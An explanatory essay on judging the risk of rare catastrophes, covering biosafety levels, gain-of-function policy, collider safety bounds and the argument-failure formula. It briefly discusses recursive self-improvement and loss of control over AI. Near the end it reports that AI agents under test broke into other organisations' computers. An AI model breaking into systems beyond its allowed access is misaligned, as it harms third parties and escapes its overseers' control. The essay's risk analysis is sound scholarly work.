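# Lab accidents and the assessment of unlikely catastrophes from new technologies

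## What it means to assess a danger that has no record

The assessment of unlikely catastrophes is a branch of risk analysis. It deals with events that would do enormous harm, that have little or no history, and that most people who work on the technology consider improbable. Physicists faced the problem before the first atomic bomb test, and again before they switched on large particle colliders. Today it comes up mainly with new biotechnology, laboratories that study or alter dangerous viruses, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems that help build their own successors. Somebody has to decide whether such work should go ahead, but the usual basis for that decision, a record of how often things have gone wrong, is missing or thin.

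An insurer can estimate the risk of house fires from a large record of past fires. The National Safety Council's *Fire-related Fatalities and Injuries* reports one home fire every 96 seconds in the United States, or about 330,000 a year. From 2014 to 2018, according to the news service Stacker, homeowners made 0.28 fire and lightning claims a year for every 100 insured houses. The average claim was $79,785, so these claims cost insurers about $223 per house per year. Nobody can tell which house will burn, but this hardly matters to the insurer. As Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Chapter 7 Premium Foundations* explains, the average loss over many similar and independent policies comes close to the expected loss.

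In October 2014 the US government paused its funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Gain-of-function work gives a microbe new properties or strengthens those it has, and the experiments that caused alarm could make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. In March 2015 the National Institutes of Health gave the consultancy Gryphon Scientific a contract to assess the risks and benefits, worth $1.1 million according to CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate*. Two of Gryphon's analysts, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), wrote in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk of Laboratory Accidents* that their client had asked for the absolute risk of a biosafety incident. Too much of the data needed to calculate it did not exist, so they supplied a relative risk instead. Gryphon's slides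 for a government advisory board, *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016), define relative risk as the change in risk when a laboratory works with a modified strain instead of the natural one.

A relative risk estimate helps in choosing between two experiments, but it doesn't show whether either is safe. An experiment ten times as risky as another could have a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of causing a catastrophe or a one-in-a-hundred chance, and those risks call for very different decisions.

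### Laboratories, pathogens and self-improving AI

Biosafety levels grade laboratories from 1 to 4 by how strictly they contain the agents they handle. A BSL-3 laboratory is separated from other work areas, has double-door entry, keeps its air pressure lower than its surroundings so that air flows inwards, and filters the air it releases. BSL-4 laboratories handle agents that are often lethal and usually have no vaccine or treatment, so they add further barriers, typically sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) notes that the right level depends on the procedure as well as the microbe.

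The laboratory counterpart of the house-year is the laboratory-year, one laboratory working for one year. Even this denominator is uncertain. Garbuglia and colleagues found one survey that lists 110 BSL-4 laboratories worldwide, another that lists 69 (some still under construction), and a World Health Organization figure of 43.

A laboratory-acquired infection is an infection that a worker catches from material handled in the laboratory. A pathogen escape is the release of a disease agent into the community or the environment, for example through a leaking pipe or an infected worker who goes home. Most escaped microbes would not spread far. The fear of a global disaster concerns potential pandemic pathogens, which are probably both virulent and easily spread among people, and to which few people are immune.

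The corresponding worry about AI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and those systems then do more of that research. The mathematician I. J. Good raised the possibility in the 1960s. People who fear it think capabilities could grow faster than anyone's ability to check or control them.

### Probability, consequence and expected loss

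Everyday talk of "danger" runs two things together. Probability is how likely an event is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Consequence is how much harm the event would do. Expected loss is their product:

*expected loss = probability × size of the harm*

The insurer's $223 is an expected loss. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths has an expected loss of 1,000 lives, even though the only possible outcomes are no deaths, which is almost certain, and a billion deaths. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves study, but that the same extra chance of a house fire does not. By the National Safety Council's figures, American home fires killed 8.9 people per 1,000 reported fires in 2024, so a one-in-a-million chance of a house fire has an expected loss of about nine billionths of a life.

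It is less clear that multiplying probability by harm is the right way to weigh a disaster that can happen only once. An insurer's losses average out across its policies, but a global catastrophe has nothing to average out against. *Making the uninsurable insurable*, by the actuarial consultancy Milliman, draws a similar distinction between car collisions, whose yearly total barely changes for a large insurer, and extreme events, for which expected losses can become impossible to quantify. Ord and colleagues address part of this difficulty by noting that many people who reject plain expected loss do so because they are averse to risk, and a risk-averse person rates the small chance of a billion deaths as *worse* than the certain loss of 1,000 lives. Expected loss is therefore a minimum estimate of how bad the risk is, both for these people and for those who accept plain expected loss. This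 doesn't hold for someone who thinks sufficiently small probabilities should count for nothing, a position that belongs to the debate over decision rules.

### Estimates and bounds

A risk estimate is a figure for how likely an event is, such as the claim rate for house fires. A risk bound is an upper limit on that likelihood, and the true value may be anywhere below it. When an event has never happened, the evidence often supports only a bound.

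Suppose a group of laboratories has worked for 1,000 laboratory-years without starting an epidemic. If the true rate were one epidemic per 1,000 laboratory-years, there would be about a 37 per cent chance of such a clean record, so the record cannot exclude that rate. It is strong evidence against a rate of one per 100 laboratory-years, but it barely helps distinguish one per 100,000 from one per ten million.

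Confusion between the two led to an error in the dispute over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. Some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical speck of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A group of physicists, Dar and colleagues, reasoned from the observed rate of exploding stars that the chance of this was below 2 in 100 million over the machine's ten-year life. They added that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Kent (2003) pointed out the error in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. Five hundred million years is 50 million times the planned run, and 50 million times 2 in 100 million is 1, so over that period the bound does not rule out even the near-certain destruction of the Earth.

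Kent tests a bound by asking whether one would go ahead if the true risk were known to equal it. With about six billion people alive at the time, a risk of 2 in 100 million comes to 120 expected deaths, and he thought it clear that no government would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a panel on the question at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. The multiplication is right for Kent's purpose, which was to ask whether the bound alone could reassure the public. De Rujula's objection would hold if anyone took the 120 for a forecast, since the real risk is zero on current theory, as Kent himself says.

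### The argument in numbered steps

The case against relying on a low figure runs as follows.

1. A failure could cause vast harm that nobody could undo.
2. The probability of that failure seems low.
3. The impression that it is low rests on the absence of past disasters, or on a model that nobody has tested against such an event.
4. The technology may change faster than evidence about it accumulates.
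5. Therefore the low figure cannot, by itself, show that the work is safe.

This conclusion does not imply that the work is dangerous or that anyone should stop it, and a low figure may still be informative when combined with other evidence.

Few people deny that a pandemic virus could do harm on this scale. Ritterson and Casagrande consider a serious laboratory accident already extremely unlikely, but write that one could kill more people than all aviation and industrial accidents combined. With AI, people dispute both how large the harm could be and whether it is unlikely. Some researchers find a loss of control over AI far-fetched, while others think it likely.

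Experts disagree more about what supports the low figures. Some biosafety analysts think their own estimates are well supported, because they can combine the record of smaller laboratory accidents with epidemiologists' models of how influenza spreads. The physicists who reviewed RHIC for Brookhaven thought well-established theory was sufficient without any record. Others doubt that the past is as free of serious accidents as the argument requires. Many virologists suspect that a laboratory or a vaccine trial released the influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977, and the origin of COVID-19 remains unsettled.

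The pace of change probably matters less for some parts of the problem than for others. The rate at which people drop tubes changes little from year to year, so data on human error in laboratories may stay useful for a long time, even as the microbes in the tubes change. An AI developer, however, replaces the system itself between assessments. The evidence is mixed on whether new systems arrive faster than testing can keep up.

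### Three ways of operating blind

Operating blind means acting with no record of the disaster in question, no tested model of it, and no assurance that a warning would come in time to stop. An activity can lack one of these and still have the others.

The lack of a record is most serious when analysts cannot even list what might go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with medicine. A regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does, and needs to learn only how often it occurs in people who take the drug. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a harder case, in which people can name the possible events but cannot assign them probabilities. Carpenter and colleagues argue that with the most advanced AI, nobody has yet imagined some of the relevant events. They also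 warn of what they call the Lucretius problem, the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience.

A model can substitute for a record if someone has tested it. Gryphon's analysts built one for laboratory accidents and concluded that human error dominated the risk. In their scenarios, the chance that a worker would respond wrongly to an exhaust fan's failure alarm was roughly 30 times the chance that the fan would fail. But they found only one set of error data measured directly in biological workplaces, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota, so they took most of their error rates from aerospace and nuclear power. Those rates may be about right for laboratories, but nobody had checked.

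Expertise is a poor substitute for such a check. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, as Ord and colleagues recount, the designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb produced 15. Their model had left out the contribution of lithium-7, an ingredient that turned out to supply most of the energy. Scientists tolerate such errors because they can usually correct them later. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* argues that although researchers routinely dismiss a hypothesis that has a 1 per cent chance of being right, anyone trying to rule out a global catastrophe should find even a one-in-a-million chance of error alarming.

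Warnings are the last protection, and they have to arrive early enough and reach the right people. In 1974 a TWA airliner crashed near Washington, killing 92 people. A United Airlines flight had narrowly avoided a crash from the same cause a few weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. In a laboratory the warning may be a worker's own exposure, which is useful only if the worker notices it, reports it and goes into isolation before infecting anyone else. If recursive self-improvement lets each generation of AI systems build the next one faster, the time between the first clear sign of trouble and the point when people can no longer intervene may be short, though nobody can yet say how short.

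### The main responses

People who accept that they lack the data to judge a danger still disagree about what to do. Some would calculate anyway and refine the result. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters then estimate their probabilities and losses, in repeated rounds. American terrorism insurers already do something similar. In 2024 the government asked them to price a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *An Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific RA* (2017) uses Gryphon's relative results to work towards the absolute probability of a pandemic, which Gryphon had not given. Ritterson and Casagrande would collect the missing data first, and thought $5 million a year would make a real difference.

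Ord and colleagues are more inclined to distrust very small probability estimates, because the chance that the reasoning is flawed may be far larger than the estimate.

A different answer puts the burden of proof on those who create the risk. US policy on pathogens moved partly in this direction in July 2026. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) reports that the government no longer funds "dangerous gain-of-function" research, and funds borderline projects only after a risk-benefit analysis and a review by an independent body. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) welcomes the case-by-case review because no list of forbidden experiments can cover everything that research may produce. He also notes that the policy places responsibility on the scientist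 who leads the project.

Most technologies became safe through trial and error. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* opposes the race to build superhuman AI, and an essay on its website, *Will there be warning shots?*, grants that this method worked for spaceflight and aviation. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers found out what had gone wrong and changed their methods. According to the essay, AI developers respond to unexpected behaviour by retraining the system until the behaviour becomes rare, without establishing its cause. Many developers would dispute that description. On either view, trial and error requires survivors who can study the failure.

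## Theoretical proofs of safety and the chance that they are wrong

People cannot learn from a failure that nobody survives, but they can try to prove beforehand that it cannot happen. Physicists first tried this in the 1940s at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Some of them feared that an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the heat would make neighbouring nuclei fuse too, until the reaction had consumed the atmosphere. Steam thrown up from the oceans might conceivably sustain a similar reaction.

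Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller examined these possibilities in a Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. As Kent summarises it, they concluded that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to sustain a chain reaction, that a reaction consuming the whole atmosphere was even less likely, and that steam was less dangerous than air. But they saw a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way than they had analysed. Their argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis, so they thought further work highly desirable. Kent finds their case convincing, but they gave no estimate of the risk and no results from which to derive one.

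In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. By her account, Compton had decided to call off the tests if the calculated chance of global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and it came out slightly lower. Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation could produce this number. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, a central figure in the wartime analysis, who answered through an intermediary. Bethe thought that no plausible process could create the conditions for ignition, so the analysis did not support any statement about probabilities. He suggested that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head", and thought it far too large. As far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected Buck's account, so he probably did give her the figure.

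If physicists conclude from a calculation that a disaster is impossible, the only remaining risk is that they are mistaken, and they cannot use the same calculation to estimate how likely that is.

### The argument-failure formula

Ord and colleagues put this point into a formula. Argument failure is the case in which the reasoning behind a probability is itself flawed. Let *X* stand for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound. If the catastrophe happens, the argument was either sound or flawed, so the total probability is the sum of the two cases:

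*P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)*

The probability that two things are both true equals the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Writing *P(X | A)* for the probability of the catastrophe given a sound argument, the sum becomes:

*P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)*

Experts who calculate a risk supply only *P(X | A)*. The public needs to know *P(X)*.

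Suppose that a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, and if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. Then:

*P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001*

The overall risk is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so the overall risk would be almost the same if the experts had reported one in a trillion. Even if an argument concludes that a disaster is impossible, making *P(X | A)* zero, *P(X)* can still be well above zero.

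Ord and colleagues based the one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw partly on retractions. Journals in the biomedical database MEDLINE had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Journals do not retract every flawed paper, so the rate of serious errors is presumably higher. But Ord and colleagues accept that papers in the hard sciences may contain fewer errors than biomedical ones. The retraction rate is also a rough guide to the chance of error in a safety argument that hostile readers have checked line by line. And not every error that invalidates a paper would mean that an experiment judged safe is dangerous.

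### Errors of theory, model and calculation

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculation. To work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer starts from a theory of gravity. The model applies that theory to this particular asteroid, with its measured position, speed and mass, and settles which other bodies to include. The calculation then works out the path. Ord and colleagues ask only that a theory or model be *adequate*, meaning accurate enough for the question, since Newton's laws are good enough for asteroids though they fail for electrons in an atom. If *T*, *M* and *C* stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, then:

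*P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)*

Someone who is 99 per cent sure of each should give the whole argument about a 3 per cent chance of failing.

Calculation errors are common even when a life depends on the answer. Hospital studies imply that staff give the wrong dose 1 to 2 per cent of the time when they administer drugs. Ord and colleagues expect risk analysts to do better, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations. One published calculation of the pandemic risk from influenza research contains an arithmetic error.

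Review does not always catch such mistakes. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how a magnet unit exploded during a 2007 test at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that had built the unit, said that the designers had missed "some very simple balance of forces", and that four engineering reviews had missed it too.

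Castle Bravo, the 1954 nuclear test, shows how a model can fail even when the theory is sound. The designers at Los Alamos understood the nuclear physics, but their model of the explosion omitted lithium-7, and they underestimated the yield by a factor of between two and four. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The error occurred even though this was a hard science and everyone involved knew that the stakes were high. Still, the explosion came nowhere near igniting the atmosphere, so a serious flaw in an argument does not necessarily lead to the worst outcome.

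An error in a theory is harder to find than an error in arithmetic because the people who check the work usually accept the same theory. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old. Radioactive decay heats the Earth from within, but nobody had yet discovered radioactivity, so checking Kelvin's arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

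### Cosmic rays and the strangelet bound

The longest public argument over a proof of safety concerned particle colliders. In 1999, as the RHIC accelerator at Brookhaven was about to start, *Scientific American* printed a letter asking whether it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek brought up the idea of a killer strangelet in his reply. Johnson's article *The Black Hole Case* (2009) observes that his reply, meant to calm the first fear, seems to have set off a new one.

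Wilczek then reviewed the dangers for Brookhaven with Jaffe, Busza and another colleague. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* lists four conditions for a strangelet disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do damage, a collision would have to be able to make one, and the lump would have to be negatively charged. A positively charged strangelet would surround itself with electrons, as an ordinary nucleus does, and stop reacting. The reviewers considered every condition unlikely. Producing a strangelet in a collision would be like making an ice cube in a furnace, because strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot.

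Another argument for RHIC's safety came from observation. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding with matter for billions of years. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10²⁸ times, at energies matching those of an older Brookhaven accelerator, without destroying the Moon. RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If collisions of this kind were dangerous, it seems they would already have caused a catastrophe.

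The comparison between RHIC and cosmic rays hitting the Moon is weakened by a difference in how fast the debris moves. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge almost at rest and settle in the surrounding material. When a cosmic ray hits the stationary Moon, the debris flies forward at close to the speed of light, and further impacts would probably break up a strangelet before it could stop. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore looked for natural collisions that produce slow debris.

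1. Two cosmic rays occasionally meet nearly head-on in space. Any strangelet they make moves slowly enough to survive.
2. The galaxy's magnetic field holds the strangelet in place until it comes to rest in the gas between the stars. Some of this gas later forms new stars.
3. A strangelet inside a star would convert it to strange matter and release enough energy to resemble a supernova, the explosion of a dying star.
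4. A typical galaxy has no more than about five supernovae every thousand years. Astronomers would have noticed if strangelets were adding half as many again.
5. The chance of making a slow strangelet in one RHIC collision must therefore be below 1 in 10¹⁹. With 20 billion collisions a year, this limits the risk to 2 in a billion a year, or 2 in 100 million over ten years.

If strange matter consumed stars slowly instead of exploding them, the ten-year bound would weaken to 2 in a million.

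Even the stronger bound fails under some assumptions. A strangelet might last longer than a ten-millionth of a second, long enough to reach solid matter at RHIC, but decay before it became part of a star. Jaffe and colleagues accept that the bound would then be worthless. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, also by Kent, found further loopholes. The reviewers answered that a loophole in the astronomical argument does not make strangelets any more likely, and that the theoretical objections remain. This is a fair reply if the theory is right. But as Kent notes, the two arguments are not fully independent, because the astronomical bounds use theoretical assumptions too.

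Kent also criticized how physicists described the bounds. Dar and colleagues mistook a bound for proof of safety, and so did Brookhaven's reviewers. In the first version of their report, the reviewers wrote of "a comfortable margin of error", although their own figures allowed a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of destroying the Earth.

Kent later suggested how this might have happened. On the reviewers' most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving them all would be *e*⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero, so its survival looks very reassuring. But if RHIC had a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would fall to one, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be *e*⁻¹, or 37 per cent. The Moon's survival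 therefore rules out a near-certain disaster at RHIC but is compatible with a 1-in-10,000 risk.

After Kent's criticism, the reviewers removed the reassuring phrases, declined to say what level of risk was acceptable, and based their case on theory. Their recalculated bounds still went as high as 1 in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths. Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to it in April 2003. Kent's own article mistakenly gave the reviewers' weakest bound as twice its actual value. The error does not affect his argument, but he corrected it only in 2015, more than a decade later, after Johnson had queried the figures.

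### What survivors can infer from surviving

Past survival is also problematic as evidence of safety. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) point out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has not been destroyed. Even if some cosmic process wiped out a typical region of space every 10,000 years, the few survivors would look back on a safe history. This observation selection effect, also known as survivorship bias, arises because nobody is left to record the cases that went badly.

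The effect matters most for vacuum decay. Physicists have speculated that empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state, and that a violent enough collision could start a bubble of lower-energy space. The bubble would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Brookhaven's reviewers updated an estimate by Piet Hut and Martin Rees that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions of iron nuclei have occurred in the part of the universe that could have affected us. From this they derived a bound of 2 in 10³⁶ for iron, and a weaker one of 2 in 10²⁶ for the gold nuclei that RHIC would use. Both bounds are far lower than the strangelet bound, but they rest entirely on the fact that we are here. The supernova argument avoids this problem because astronomers can observe other stars exploding without being destroyed themselves.

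Tegmark and Bostrom tried to correct for the bias. For black holes and strangelets, they relied on the survival of objects whose destruction need not have killed us, such as the other planets and very old stars. For vacuum decay, they used the time when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, because nobody could see a bubble approaching at the speed of light. If vacuum decay were frequent, most planets with living observers would have formed early, before much of space had been destroyed, and a planet that formed as late as the Earth would be very unusual. From models of planet formation they concluded, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that such disasters strike a given place less than once in about a billion years. Brookhaven's reviewers had suggested that natural collisions were at least 1,000 times as likely to cause a disaster as colliders, so Tegmark and Bostrom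 put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year.

Kent objected again in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not yet exist. If planets face a constant danger only after they form, early and late planets are equally likely to last long enough for observers to evolve, so we can't infer anything about the danger from the Earth's formation date. He is right about asteroids, strangelets and most other hazards. Vacuum decay is an exception, because a bubble that swept through our region before the Earth formed would have stopped it from forming. Tegmark and Bostrom's extended paper, which thanks Kent for spotting loopholes in an earlier version, uses the formation date only for vacuum decay, so the argument still holds in that form.

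Kent's other objection is more serious. Under the reviewers' most cautious assumptions, natural collisions are only about ten times as dangerous as colliders. Using that ratio would weaken the bound to one in 10 billion a year. Kent also disputed that one in a trillion was "reassuringly small", because his own threshold for acceptable risk is lower.

Ord and colleagues treat the episode as a documented case of argument failure. RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found and repaired the gap. The argument was flawed, but its conclusion was right, as far as anyone can tell.

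### Three layers of argument about black holes

In the same 1999 review, Jaffe and colleagues dismissed black holes in a few paragraphs. They estimated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be too weak to form one by a factor of 10²², and called anything close to the required strength "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Two years later, as Johnson recounts, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC, then under construction, might produce black holes if space has extra dimensions. The earlier argument had not considered that possibility, although its arithmetic was correct.

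In 2003 a CERN panel concluded that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, a process predicted by the physicist Stephen Hawking. The following year a respected theorist questioned that prediction, which no experiment had confirmed. CERN then commissioned a safety argument that would hold even if black holes did not evaporate.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) sets out the basic comparison with nature. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have hit the Earth since it formed. About 10¹⁷ collisions would occur in each of the LHC's two largest detectors over their planned lives, so the equivalent of the whole programme has already happened about 100,000 times on Earth alone. But the old difficulty about speed still applies, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray might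 fly straight through the planet, whereas one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay.

In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano gave a series of safety arguments, each meant to hold if the previous one failed.

They first argued that the black holes would decay. One reason is Hawking radiation. A more general reason is that, in quantum physics, an object made from ordinary particles can normally turn back into them. For a black hole this small, the natural time scale for that is around 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

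If the black holes did not decay, most would carry an electric charge, because they would form from charged quarks. Electric forces would slow a charged black hole and stop it inside the Earth or the Sun, even if a cosmic ray had made it at high speed. The Earth would then have been collecting them for billions of years without harm. This argument does not apply to a black hole that loses its charge, but the process that removes charge rests on much the same principles as Hawking radiation. If those principles are wrong, the black hole probably stays charged. This link between the first two layers strengthens the case for safety.

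Finally, Giddings and Mangano supposed that black holes were both stable and neutral, and calculated how fast they would grow. In the theories that allow the LHC to make them, gravity is unusually strong at very short distances and becomes normal beyond a "crossover radius". If that radius is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth would take longer than the natural lifetime of the solar system to do any damage. If it is larger, the black hole could grow faster. But for any radius above about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would also have made black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast ones. Those black holes would have destroyed the stars quickly, yet astronomers observe many that are at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so every possible radius falls under at least one argument. Giddings and Mangano assumed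 the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in dense stars, which makes the result harder to overturn.

Ord and colleagues praise this layered structure. If three independent arguments each had a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing, all three would fail only once in a million cases. The true figure is probably higher because the arguments share some physics, but layering them is still much safer than relying on a single chain of reasoning.

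Johnson is less impressed, mainly because of who did the work. Five physicists wrote CERN's 2008 review, and four of them, including Mangano, belonged to its own Theory Division. Giddings was expecting a visiting post at CERN while he worked on the paper. Independent experts would have been hard to find, because by CERN's own count half the world's particle physicists go there for their research. When the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that the danger remained, Giddings and Mangano answered some of his points but not all. Ellis told *Physics World* in 2010 that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion", though he accepted that people were entitled to have CERN demonstrate the case. None of this shows a flaw in the physics, but it does raise the chance that one would go unnoticed, because people tend to check welcome answers less carefully than unwelcome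 ones.

### How much the formula proves

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to both machines. The argument by Dar and colleagues takes about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. Ord and colleagues write that this would "easily overshadow" a risk of 2 in a billion a year.

The comparison is a little too quick, because 0.3 per cent is the chance of a mistake, and most mistakes would not mean that RHIC destroys the Earth. For the possibility of error to add as much risk as the ten-year bound of 2 in 100 million, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be at least 1 in 150,000. It might be that high, but showing this would take a separate argument. Dar and colleagues had also chosen pessimistic values at many steps, so a modest error at one of them could leave the conclusion intact.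 Johnson goes further than Ord and colleagues and calls a very low calculated probability "virtually meaningless" once the chance of error exceeds it, which is too strong because, again, most errors would not mean disaster.

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues turned the question round and asked how small the numbers would have to be. Let *L* be the largest acceptable number of expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the risk is acceptable only if:

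*P(X | not A) × P(not A) ≤ L ÷ 6.5 billion*

If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw is only 1 in 10,000, which Ord and colleagues thought generous, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They stressed that the numbers were illustrative, but they could find no plausible set that met the limit without substantial further argument. They concluded that the 2008 safety report should not be the final word, and called for further work by people inside and outside physics.

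The result is very sensitive to the assumed chance of a flaw. If the three layers failed together only once in a million cases, the chance of disaster given failure could be as high as 15 per cent and still meet the same limit. A physicist who trusts the layers will therefore find the LHC acceptable, while someone who doubts that they are independent may not. They disagree about the chance of a flaw, which the formula cannot settle because it takes that chance as an input.

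One objection to this approach is that additional uncertainty could just as well lower the risk as raise it. Ord and colleagues reply that this is true of ordinary probabilities but not of extremely small ones. If the stated chance is one in a billion, correcting an error could lower it by at most one in a billion but could raise it by far more. This answer is convincing, but it needs a small adjustment when the stated figure is an upper bound, since the true risk may already be far lower. In that case, the possibility of error raises the upper bound but may not change the best estimate.

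The approach might also seem to forbid everything, since nobody can prove with certainty that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two risks cancel out. This answer is harder to apply to a new experiment, because someone has to judge which mechanisms are plausible, and in 1999 the experts thought black holes at a collider were not. Similar reasoning can also favour research. Kent acknowledges that a collider has some small chance of leading to a discovery that saves many lives, which could offset part of the small chance of catastrophe. Pushed to extremes, this kind of weighing leads to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a tiny chance of an enormous outcome overrides every ordinary consideration.

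Critics can also apply the argument to itself, since it too may be mistaken. Ord and colleagues accept this and calculate how it affects the risk. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and that people should take reported probabilities at face value. In their original example, the overall risk is then 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the reported figure. This is probably their best reply, since even a reader who thinks they are very likely wrong has to revise the number substantially.

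The hardest objection concerns *P(X | not A)*, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Nobody has measured this value, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be. Their example used one in a thousand, which gave an overall risk of one in a million. If the value were one in a million instead, the overall risk would be about two in a billion, only twice the reported figure. The history in this section gives weak grounds for thinking the value is often small, since the known errors at Castle Bravo and in the RHIC reviews did not end in global disaster. But that record is subject to the same selection effect that Tegmark and Bostrom described, because an error that destroyed the world would have left nobody to record it.

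The formula is therefore more useful for showing what a very low risk estimate leaves out than for producing a better one. To make such estimates more reliable, Ord and colleagues recommend that separate groups repeat the calculations, that analysts check whether independent theories and models give the same answer, and that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real. Kent recommends that society agree on acceptable risk limits well in advance, through a debate that includes experts with no stake in the experiment.

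Ord and colleagues add a test for methods of estimating disasters. If a method also predicts how often smaller accidents should occur, analysts can compare its predictions with what happens. Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have small accidents every year, so analysts can use the test there. They could not use it for colliders, because the Earth turning into strange matter has no minor version.

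## Accident records from biology and AI laboratories

Nobody keeps a complete worldwide list of accidents in laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Researchers compile partial lists from journal articles, news stories and government reports, and each team decides what to include. In 2026 AI developers began to disclose their own accidents, after agents under test broke into other organisations' computers. Both records contain a good deal about how containment fails, but very little that could be used to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

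### Infections and escapes

The longest list, in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026), covers 70 reported pathogen leaks between 1901 and 2024. In 56, people in the wider community caught the disease, and 29 led to at least one death. The list goes well beyond research laboratories. Of the seven outbreaks examined closely, one began at a Soviet military anthrax plant and three involved vaccine manufacturers. In 1955, for example, Cutter Laboratories in California failed to kill the virus in some batches of its polio vaccine, which left 164 people severely paralysed and killed 10. The virus reached them through the vaccine itself, so whether this was a laboratory escape depends on the definition.

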